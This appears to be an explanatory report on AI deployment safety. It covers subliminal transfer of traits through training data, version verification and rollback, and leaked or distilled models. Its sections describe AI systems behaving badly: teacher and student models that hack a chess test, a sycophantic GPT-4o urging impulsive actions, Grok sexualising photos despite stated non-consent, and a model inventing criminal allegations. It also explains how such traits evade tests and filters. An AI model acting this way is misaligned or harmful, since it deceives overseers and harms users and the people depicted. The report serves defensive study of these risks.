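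Comparing weights cannot reliably identify a model trained on another model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent if it started from different random weights. If both models started from the same base, the comparison detects the shared base but not the training on outputs. Keeping records of the data is the best protection, so any program that saves Coder's answers should register them as a dataset with Coder as the parent.

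### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing harmful answers from Coder's dataset may not reliably make the rest safe to train on. In experiments on subliminal learning, models picked up traits from data that seemed unrelated to those traits.

In a study reported in 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy also came to prefer owls. Researchers call the model that produces the data the "teacher" and the model that learns from it the "student".

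Several of the same researchers have since shown that traits more worrying than a liking for owls can pass to a student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's internal activity so that it cheated in a chess test, which it could win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They then trained students on 100,000 number sequences from this teacher.

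The students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. Students trained on numbers from a normal teacher or a randomly altered one did so in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone was not enough to cause the hacking. Each student played only 64 games, so the exact rates are uncertain, but all three students of the hacking teacher reached at least 50%.

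In another experiment, the researchers trained a teacher model to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student models were trained only on numbers, but they replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. Testers could easily miss such a trait because it appears only under a particular condition.

In the chess test and the main French result, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone. Companies often use this method. Students trained on only the numbers still picked up the French habit, but this took 50 times as much data.

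#### Ordinary text and scoring

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary questions and answers instead of number lists, which are an unusual way to train a chatbot. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful medical or sports answers, then had these teacher models answer harmless questions. A separate model filtered out any answers that were still harmful.

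| Model | Share of misaligned answers in later tests |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Student trained on teachers' answers to maths problems | 25.6% |
| Student trained on teachers' filtered answers to general questions | 57.6% |
| Student trained on its own answers to general questions, scored by teachers | 67.2% |
| Teachers | 83.3% |

Some of the increase from maths could be a side effect of the extra training, which can weaken earlier safety training. The result from scoring is the most surprising, because these students were not trained on any teacher-written text. They generated their own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability it gave to each token. In a similar experiment with another model, filtering out the student's harmful answers during training did not prevent the effect.

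A developer should therefore record which models scored the training data as well as which models wrote it. If Coder had only graded another model's answers, the tracing program would still need a link from Coder to that model.

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where a student misbehaves, while the data affects how much of the behaviour the student picks up. The same process can also help repair a model. When they used a well-behaved teacher to train misaligned students on general questions, the students returned almost to the original model's level.

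#### Whether the models need the same base

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They showed mathematically that if two models start with the same weights, training the student to copy the teacher's outputs on any topic tends to move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's. This can pass on a trait that has nothing to do with the topic. In a model with different starting weights, the same change in output may require quite different changes to the weights.

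Later experiments gave similar results. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters. A student with the same base improved at the task from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on the teacher's unrelated answers. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, about the same as without the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that number lists did not pass animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

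However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker. With number lists and small Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base as their teacher showed a stronger preference than every comparison model, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of students did so, and the median gain among them was 0.8 points. But a few of these students gained far more, up to 61 points.

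When the teachers instead supplied probabilities for text that the students wrote, students with the same base had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues mostly studied animal preferences in small models, so it is uncertain whether bad behaviour in a large model would follow the same pattern. Still, using a different base probably lowers the risk without removing it.

#### How fragile the effect is

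Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did produce it by training a whole model, although that model had only 160 million weights. LoRA therefore does not seem necessary, but the training method clearly matters.

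Test results for inherited traits can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's standard system prompt to train a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the original 8.9%. Testers who use a different prompt from the one in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

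The signal is hard to find by reading the data. Tang and colleagues generated random lists in which each number appeared about as often as in the teacher's lists. In Pythia models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. The signal was largely in how often certain numbers appeared across thousands of lists, so no single list would have looked suspicious.

Researchers are developing automated ways to detect these traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes methods for finding the parts of a dataset that carry a hidden trait. It also describes combining models trained on several datasets to keep the trait out of the final output, although each model still learns it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait from changes in the student's weights, without the training data. This could help a company that has lost its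 records, but developers can't yet rely on such methods to confirm that a dataset from a failed version is safe.

#### What to do with a failed version's data

If Coder has a bad tendency, the safest course is to discard its answers and generate new ones with a model that passed. This is especially important when the student shares Coder's base model, which is common inside a company because pretraining is expensive. If replacing the data would cost a lot, the company could first train a small student on it and compare that student with one trained on data from a sound model. Testers should use both the training prompts and the prompts customers will use.

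The risk from a typical failed version may be much smaller than these experiments suggest. The teachers misbehaved most of the time, while a real coding agent might use a forbidden password in one task out of 10,000. Such an agent could pass on very little of this habit, though testers would also find such a rare habit hard to detect in the student. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much the effect matters in commercial training.

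Student models can also learn bad behaviour from examples that a filter missed. They may learn dangerous skills without learning the teacher's refusals. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* discusses this problem in connection with outsiders who copy OpenAI's models.

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI announced that it would run alignment tests on models used only internally or "as teachers for distillation", and that it would filter synthetic data more strictly. Testing the teachers is more important, because the experiments show that filtered data can still carry a trait. OpenAI had stopped using the July model's derivatives, but did not specify in its account whether it had also put on hold the data that these models had written or scored.

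### Proving that the served version is the tested one

A developer that uses a registry and an approved list can check internally that it is serving the right version. Customers and regulators have to trust those checks unless the developer can prove which weights produced an answer. In principle, the developer could prove this with special hardware or cryptography.

#### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory and produce an attestation, a signed statement of what they loaded. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If the program checks the hash of the weights before loading them, a customer can compare the statement with the hash in the published test report.

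The customer also needs to know that the answer came from the attested program, because the developer could otherwise show an attestation from one machine and send answers from another. To prove this, the program can create a new key pair inside the protected memory, include the public key in the attestation, and use the private key to secure its connection with the customer.

The proof should also cover the system prompt and filters. This creates extra work because every change to the serving software produces a new hash. A company that updates its software daily would need to publish and approve a new hash each day. The company also needs suitable chips throughout its service, and encrypting data as it moves between those chips takes some time.

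Customers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken such protections, and the company running the model usually has that access or rents from someone who does. Attested hardware is therefore better at preventing accidental mix-ups and dishonesty by individual employees than at stopping a determined company from cheating.

#### Cryptographic proofs

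A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the developer to one exact set of weights without revealing them. The developer can then prove mathematically that a particular answer came from running those weights on a particular prompt, and a customer can check the proof quickly.

Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, because the developer has to translate billions of calculations into a form the proof system can check. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as an answer, proving every answer would be impractical, but proving one in 10,000 would add only about 10% to the developer's computing.

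A random sample can still reveal substitutions. Suppose the company gives a million answers a day and secretly uses a different version for 1% of them. With one proof for every 10,000 answers, it would have to produce 100 proofs a day. After three days, the chance that at least one of the 300 sampled answers came from the wrong version would be

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

An outsider should choose which answers the company must prove came from the tested version, and should choose them only after the answers have gone out. If the company knew the sample in advance, it could use the tested version for only those answers. The sample would almost certainly miss a substitution made in only one answer out of a million.

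#### Repeating the answers

Another option is to give an independent auditor a copy of the tested weights and a random sample of past prompts and answers. The auditor runs the prompts again and compares the new answers with the originals. This takes about as much computing as producing the original answers, which is less than cryptographic proofs require, so the auditor could check many more answers.

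The comparison is less exact because the same weights can give slightly different results on different chips. The auditor can allow for this by comparing token probabilities as well as the final text, but might then miss a version with only a small change. The auditor also needs to store the weights as securely as the developer does.

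## Rolling back a version across apps, APIs and cloud services

A developer that has identified a failed version has to withdraw it everywhere customers use it. Each way of accessing a model is called a deployment surface. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic's apps and API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each surface may have its own servers, filters and release schedule, so a correction on one doesn't automatically reach the others.

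### Fixed and moving version names

Software that uses a model through an API has to name the model in each request. Some names, such as gpt-image-2-2026-04-21 for an OpenAI image model, always refer to one version. Others are aliases, which the model's developer can point to a different version at any time. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to the alias in late May, June, August and October 2026. Its definition also changed, from the latest Instant model in June to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers by August.

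An alias makes a rollback easy because the developer can point it back to the older version, which moves every customer who uses it off the failed version without any change to their software. Customers who use a fixed name stay on the failed version until they change their software or the developer blocks the name. But an alias spreads a new fault just as quickly. A clinic that tested its booking assistant through an alias in June may be running different weights in August. OpenAI recommends its main models for production use and offers chat-latest for trying out recent improvements.

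A provider can change the service behind a model name without changing the name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the same names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An agent that misreads a screenshot may click the wrong button, so the results of a computer-use safety test run on 23 September might not hold after the fix. In February, when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster, it told customers that the weights were unchanged. Customers would benefit from similar notices about filters and system prompts.

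### Staged rollout and automatic stops

Developers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. They might send 1% of users to the new version while everyone else stays on the old one, compare the results, and then move to 10%, 50% and finally all users. Engineers call the first group a canary. A stop condition is a preset limit at which the software automatically halts the rollout.

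Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and a monitor flags 20 serious problems per million requests with the old version and 40 with the new one. Assuming problems occur independently, the table shows how well a one-day stop condition would work at two stages.

| Share on new version | Flags expected if it is no worse | Flags expected if it is twice as bad | Stop at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the fault |
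|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 4 | 4 flags | 14% | 57% |
| 10% | 20 | 40 | 30 flags | 2% | 96% |

The first stage, at 1%, can catch a disaster but will often miss a doubling in the rate of a rare problem, so staff may read too much into a quiet day. Ten days at 1% would provide as much data as one day at 10%, with fewer people using the new version at any one time.

The canary group may also differ from other users, for example if it has mostly short chats in English. A stop condition won't be triggered by problems it doesn't measure.

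A rollback can also fail if the developer has already reassigned the old version's servers, or if customers have built software around a feature that only the new version has. Agents halfway through a task may have to start again. The developer can avoid the server problem by keeping the old version loaded until the new one has served all users for a while, but this ties up expensive chips.

### The GPT-4o rollback

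In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them asked for deeply personal advice.

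The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an added reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

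OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve real users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared a small number of users on the new version with other users, those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems but no sycophancy test in its launch process. It decided to launch the new version because of the good test results, despite the expert testers' unease.

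OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI was trying to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday post from Sam Altman saying that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying users.

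A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to the bad version, but it might not have revealed the fault any earlier. Users in the trial liked the model, so if OpenAI had used their ratings to decide whether to stop the rollout, the ratings could have favoured continuing. OpenAI needed to test for sycophancy directly or be more willing to act on its testers' impressions.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination (made-up facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. Its blocking safety tests had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and it had measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes.

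The new rule has no threshold, so staff still have to decide how much unease is enough to stop an update. But it gives them grounds to stop one that is popular and poses no catastrophic risk. OpenAI later made this kind of decision when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra.

#### What API customers received

OpenAI's explanation covers ChatGPT but does not mention the API. In May 2025 the API had an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, similar to today's chat-latest. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that this alias continued to point to the most recent ChatGPT model. If it followed ChatGPT throughout, developers who used it got the sycophantic version and then the older one without changing their software. However, OpenAI does not appear to have published the dates the alias changed, so it may have lagged behind ChatGPT or skipped the sycophantic version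 entirely.

The update should not have affected developers who had chosen a fixed version of GPT-4o, because it changed the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI also offered its new GPT-4.1 models to developers who wanted something more stable than the alias.

### Identical weights on different servers

Even when every app, API and cloud service runs the right version, the model can behave differently across them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in August and September 2025 that made Claude's answers worse although the weights had not changed. Anthropic ran its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needed its own adjustments.

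The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem far worse. Customers' chances of meeting the fault depended heavily on the route:

| Route | Requests affected | Fix complete |
|---|---|---|
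| Anthropic's own service | 16% in the worst hour | 16 September |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at the peak | 18 September |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | 16 September |

The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some users had repeated trouble while others had none, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

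The second fault affected only Anthropic's own API. A wrong setting on its TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

A repair exposed the third fault. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software then picks one, usually from among the most likely. On TPUs, parts of this calculation used different numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most likely, so the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic had added a workaround for one such case in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a bug in the fast, approximate method the software used to find the most likely tokens. With certain settings, this method returned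 completely wrong results.

Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It did not do the same for Opus 3 until 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the same bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a precaution.

Anthropic had spot checks, benchmarks, safety evaluations and canary groups, but still took weeks to find the cause of the faults in Claude. Its tests missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The company decided to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

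All three faults concerned quality, and Anthropic does not report that they made Claude unsafe. But dropping the most likely next token could also affect safety, because if that token starts a refusal, the model may begin to comply instead. Checking the hash of the weights against an approved list, as described in the previous section, would not have detected any of these faults. A developer should therefore repeat at least a small set of safety tests on each route and kind of chip.

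### Restrictions that leave other routes open

#### Grok's image editing

From late December 2025, people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images from photographs of others, including children, without their consent. One researcher counted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or showed people undressed, over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg figures in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*. People could use Grok by tagging its public account in a post on the social network X, through a Grok tab on X, or through a separate website and app.

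On 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app remained free. TechSpot reported that even on X, the limit blocked only requests made in public replies, and that free users could still edit images on the desktop site or by pressing on a picture in the X app.

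X announced stronger measures on 14 January, which again differed between routes. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the announcement.

| Route | From 9 January | From 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | Paying users only | Also barred from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| Grok tab on X | Free | Free, but blocked from making such images where they are illegal |
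| Separate website and app | Free | No new limit announced |

The next day, Gizmodo's reporters asked the separate website for an image of Elon Musk in a bikini and got one. According to Matthews (2026), Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, also found that the website would produce nudity that Grok on X would not.

Nine Reuters reporters then asked Grok to sexualise clothed photographs of themselves and each other, often adding that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that the chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January (82%) and 29 of 43 in late January (67%), although Grok's public account no longer produced large numbers of such images. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything in between. If the requests were independent and nothing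 had changed, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests.

X dealt first with the public account. This had some value because an image in a public reply humiliates its subject in front of strangers, but anyone could still make the image through another route and post it themselves. The gap also affected regulators. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, was investigating X but said it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images because of how the law treats chatbots.

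#### Google's removal of Gemma

Gemma is a family of models whose weights Google publishes for download. In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn found that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and links to nonexistent news stories. In her first letter to Google, she told the company to "Shut it down until you can control it". Google announced on 31 October that, "to prevent confusion", it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. VentureBeat reported that Gemma remained available through the API.

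In her reply of 21 November, given in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn argued that removing the model did nothing about the developers who had already built the same weights into hundreds of products. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent allegations when asked the same question, and concluded that Google could have prevented the problem.

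Google's step made sense for the narrow problem it named. People were using a developers' tool as a reliable source of facts, and closing the website to them would reduce that. The step did not correct the model, and Google maintained that all language models hallucinate. Gemini shows that Google could offer a safer product, but it is a different model with different software around it, so the comparison does not show that Google could have made Gemma's weights equally reliable. Google could also have closed the API, but it could not have recalled the downloaded copies, which the next section discusses.

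### From restricting one user to a full shutdown

X and Google each chose a partial correction. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of such measures for hosted models, which this table illustrates.

| Correction | Example |
|---|---|
| Restrict some users | Block an abusive account, or admit only vetted customers |
| Limit how often people can use the model | Cap the number of requests per hour |
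| Remove an ability or feature | Turn off internet access or photo editing |
| Forbid certain uses | Block requests about finding software flaws |
| Shut the model down | Suspend it for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

The narrower measures work when the developer knows who or what is causing the harm. If one criminal group is misusing a model, closing its accounts doesn't affect other customers, although the group may open new ones. If an agent acts outside its permissions, the developer may instead have to cut its access to tools or shut it down. Developers can also stop a single conversation, as OpenAI does through its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra.

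O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams to prepare for corrections, and tell business customers in advance that such corrections are allowed. Telling customers in advance matters most for cloud services, where the developer may depend on a partner to make the change. A contract could name who can order a version disabled and give the partner one hour to do it. The newer *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), from the security coalition CoSAI, adapts established cybersecurity procedures to AI systems.

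#### The cost to customers

A business that depends on one version will have written its instructions and tested its product for that version. When the version is withdrawn, the business has to repeat the tests with another model, and the product may not work in the meantime. A safety withdrawal may come with no warning, whereas developers usually give plenty when they retire a model for ordinary reasons. OpenAI, for example, announced in August 2026 that it would shut down four older transcription models in February 2027.

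Even ordinary retirements can surprise users. In *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users say the API stopped recognising a Gemma 3 model that had worked the day before, although one user's account page still listed it. Gemma 4 worked, but one user wanted Gemma 3 back because it had often done its tasks perfectly. There is no sign that this was related to Blackburn's complaint.

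Suddenly withdrawing a model can itself be dangerous, for example if a hospital uses it to sort urgent messages. Customers like this need a second model they have already tested, or a way to do the work by hand. Developers can help by keeping a safe older version available and by returning a clear error when they block a fixed name. Silently redirecting the name to another version would keep the software running, but the customer would be relying on a model it had never tested.

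### How outsiders can test which version an API serves

Customers can't inspect the weights behind an API, but they can compare its answers with those from a reference copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The customer sends the same prompts to both many times, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Two sets from the same model will also differ somewhat, so the test calculates a p-value, and a very low one suggests that the API is running something other than the reference model.

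With an average of 10 answers per prompt, their best test typically detected altered models 77% of the time. In summer 2024 they used it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's published weights. A mismatch does not prove dishonesty, because a provider may have compressed the model to save money or its software may have had a fault like Anthropic's.

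The method needs a reference copy, which outsiders have for Llama but not for GPT-6 Astra or Claude. With those models, an auditor can only compare current answers with earlier ones. The auditor may then be able to tell that something has changed, for example after an alias started pointing to a different version, but not which version the developer tested for safety.

Small or occasional substitutions are also hard to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based on text alone work poorly when a provider uses a compressed copy or sends only some requests to another model. When the Amazon Bedrock fault peaked at 0.18% of requests, an auditor who sent 1,000 requests would have expected about two to be misrouted, and two slightly worse answers would not have stood out. Sticky routing makes such tests even less reliable, because one auditor's requests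 might all reach healthy servers.

Tests that use token probabilities are much more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly requested a single token and tracked the average probabilities that the API reported. They could detect changes as small as one further training step, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. An outsider could run this check hourly and learn of an unannounced update or rollback almost immediately. But the check works only if the developer provides the probabilities, which OpenAI does not do for GPT-6 Astra.

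## Copies outside the developer's control

Once other people have a model's weights, its developer cannot withdraw the model by changing an alias or switching off a server. Deleting the download page stops downloads from it and breaks any program that fetches the model there, but copies on other people's machines and websites keep working, as do models built from them.

One person is enough to make a removed model public again. Suppose 100 people download a failed version before its developer removes it, and each has a 5% chance of posting a copy somewhere, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

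1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

If 100 people have downloaded a model and each has an independent 1% chance of reposting it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Taking the model down is therefore likely to succeed only if very few people have the file, and a well-known developer's new model may reach 100 downloads very quickly.

### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, a research group at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models. The group had made the largest, which had 141 billion weights, by further training an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), which quotes a report by The Information. The board tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks, such as creating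 violent content. The researchers had "accidentally missed" this step and took the models down within hours.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and uploaded it again. One of these copies, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still online in July 2026 and showed 9,808 downloads in a month. The count may include automatic and repeated downloads, so the number of users is probably smaller, but people were clearly still using the model more than two years after Microsoft withdrew it.

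Other companies were also running the model for their customers. One of them, the hosting company OctoAI, had put it into service just before Microsoft withdrew it, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. OctoAI then ran its own toxicity tests. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone searching hosting services for the name WizardLM would have missed it.

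The researchers had published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute a work. The owner cannot later cancel that permission, so Microsoft had little basis for demanding that others delete their copies unless it argued that the researchers had no authority to grant the licence. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because its developers had missed a toxicity test before release, not because the model had failed one. The developers promised to run the test and release the model again, according to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*, but they do not appear to have done so. People with copies were left with an untested model, and its official page was replaced by an error message. A developer in this position would do better to remove the model files but keep the page,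 and use it to publish the test results, the files' hashes and the name of a safer version.

### Models of real people

The website Civitai hosts image-generation models, including small add-on files that adapt a generator to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 downloadable variants intended to produce images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. In May 2025 the site banned models of real people and tried to remove them, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

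Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Users had organised to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. The vast majority depicted female celebrities. Roughly one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on a single site, and the share could be higher because the count includes only copies the reporter found.

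The uploaders gave the files uninformative names such as "Test model", so a moderator searching for a celebrity's name would not have found them. Hugging Face could still have found exact copies by comparing its files' hashes with those Civitai had published for every model. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions. It removed some but not all of the models whose addresses Transformer sent it, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In July 2026 the nonprofit AI Forensics reported that Hugging Face was still hosting tools for making sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

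Civitai's ban meant that casual visitors to the largest collection no longer came across these models, though someone determined to find one often still could.

### Publication, theft and unauthorised use

Microsoft's researchers published their model weights on purpose. A developer can also lose control of a model through theft, a leak, or unauthorized use of a hosted model. The developer's options then depend mainly on who has the weights.

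| How the developer lost control | Who has the weights | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| It published the weights | Anyone who downloaded them | Stop offering the download, warn users, publish a better version |
| Someone stole or leaked the weights | The thief and anyone the thief shares them with | Send takedown requests, take legal action |
| Someone used a hosted model without permission | Only the developer and its partners | Close the accounts or shut the model down |

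The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them publicly as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders also pass pieces of the file to others. Meta had not permitted this, so it had better grounds than Microsoft for takedown requests. It sent some, but the weights continued to circulate. Earlier measures against theft, such as two-person approval, would not have helped much, because Meta was sending the file to many people outside the company.

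Unauthorised use of a hosted model is easier to end. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, on 7 April 2026. A small group from a private Discord channel gained access that day by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story about two weeks later.

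Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating the report of access through a vendor's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. It does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation, so most of the details depend on Bloomberg's sources.

Neither account suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could end the access without finding any files. The group reached a restricted model through an outside company's systems, and nobody stopped them for two weeks. A developer that quarantines a failed version therefore needs to check its contractors' access as well as its own staff's, and to look through usage records for requests it can't explain.

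### Distillation through an API

An outsider can also copy much of what a model can do without having its file, by training another model on its outputs. Toner (2026) explained this method, called distillation, in testimony to the US Senate. Companies routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs from the two companies' models to train competing ones.

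#### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. By September, Anthropic had accused at least seven developers and reported far larger numbers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

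| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, from May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, from May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, in June and July |

Many of these campaigns tried to make Claude write out its reasoning, which is more useful for training than an answer alone. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Alibaba's accounts all used one fixed prompt to do this, which let Anthropic link them to a single campaign.

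Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly did this with about 300,000 requests in ten days. If so, a business that had tested Moonshot's Kimi model sometimes got answers from a model it had not chosen, and its data went to a company it had no contract with.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese companies and alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. At the end of the month, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and linked the core of the campaign to people connected with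 Moonshot.

#### The replies

In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the US accusations as lacking evidence and legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It called them a double standard because, as it understood, many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

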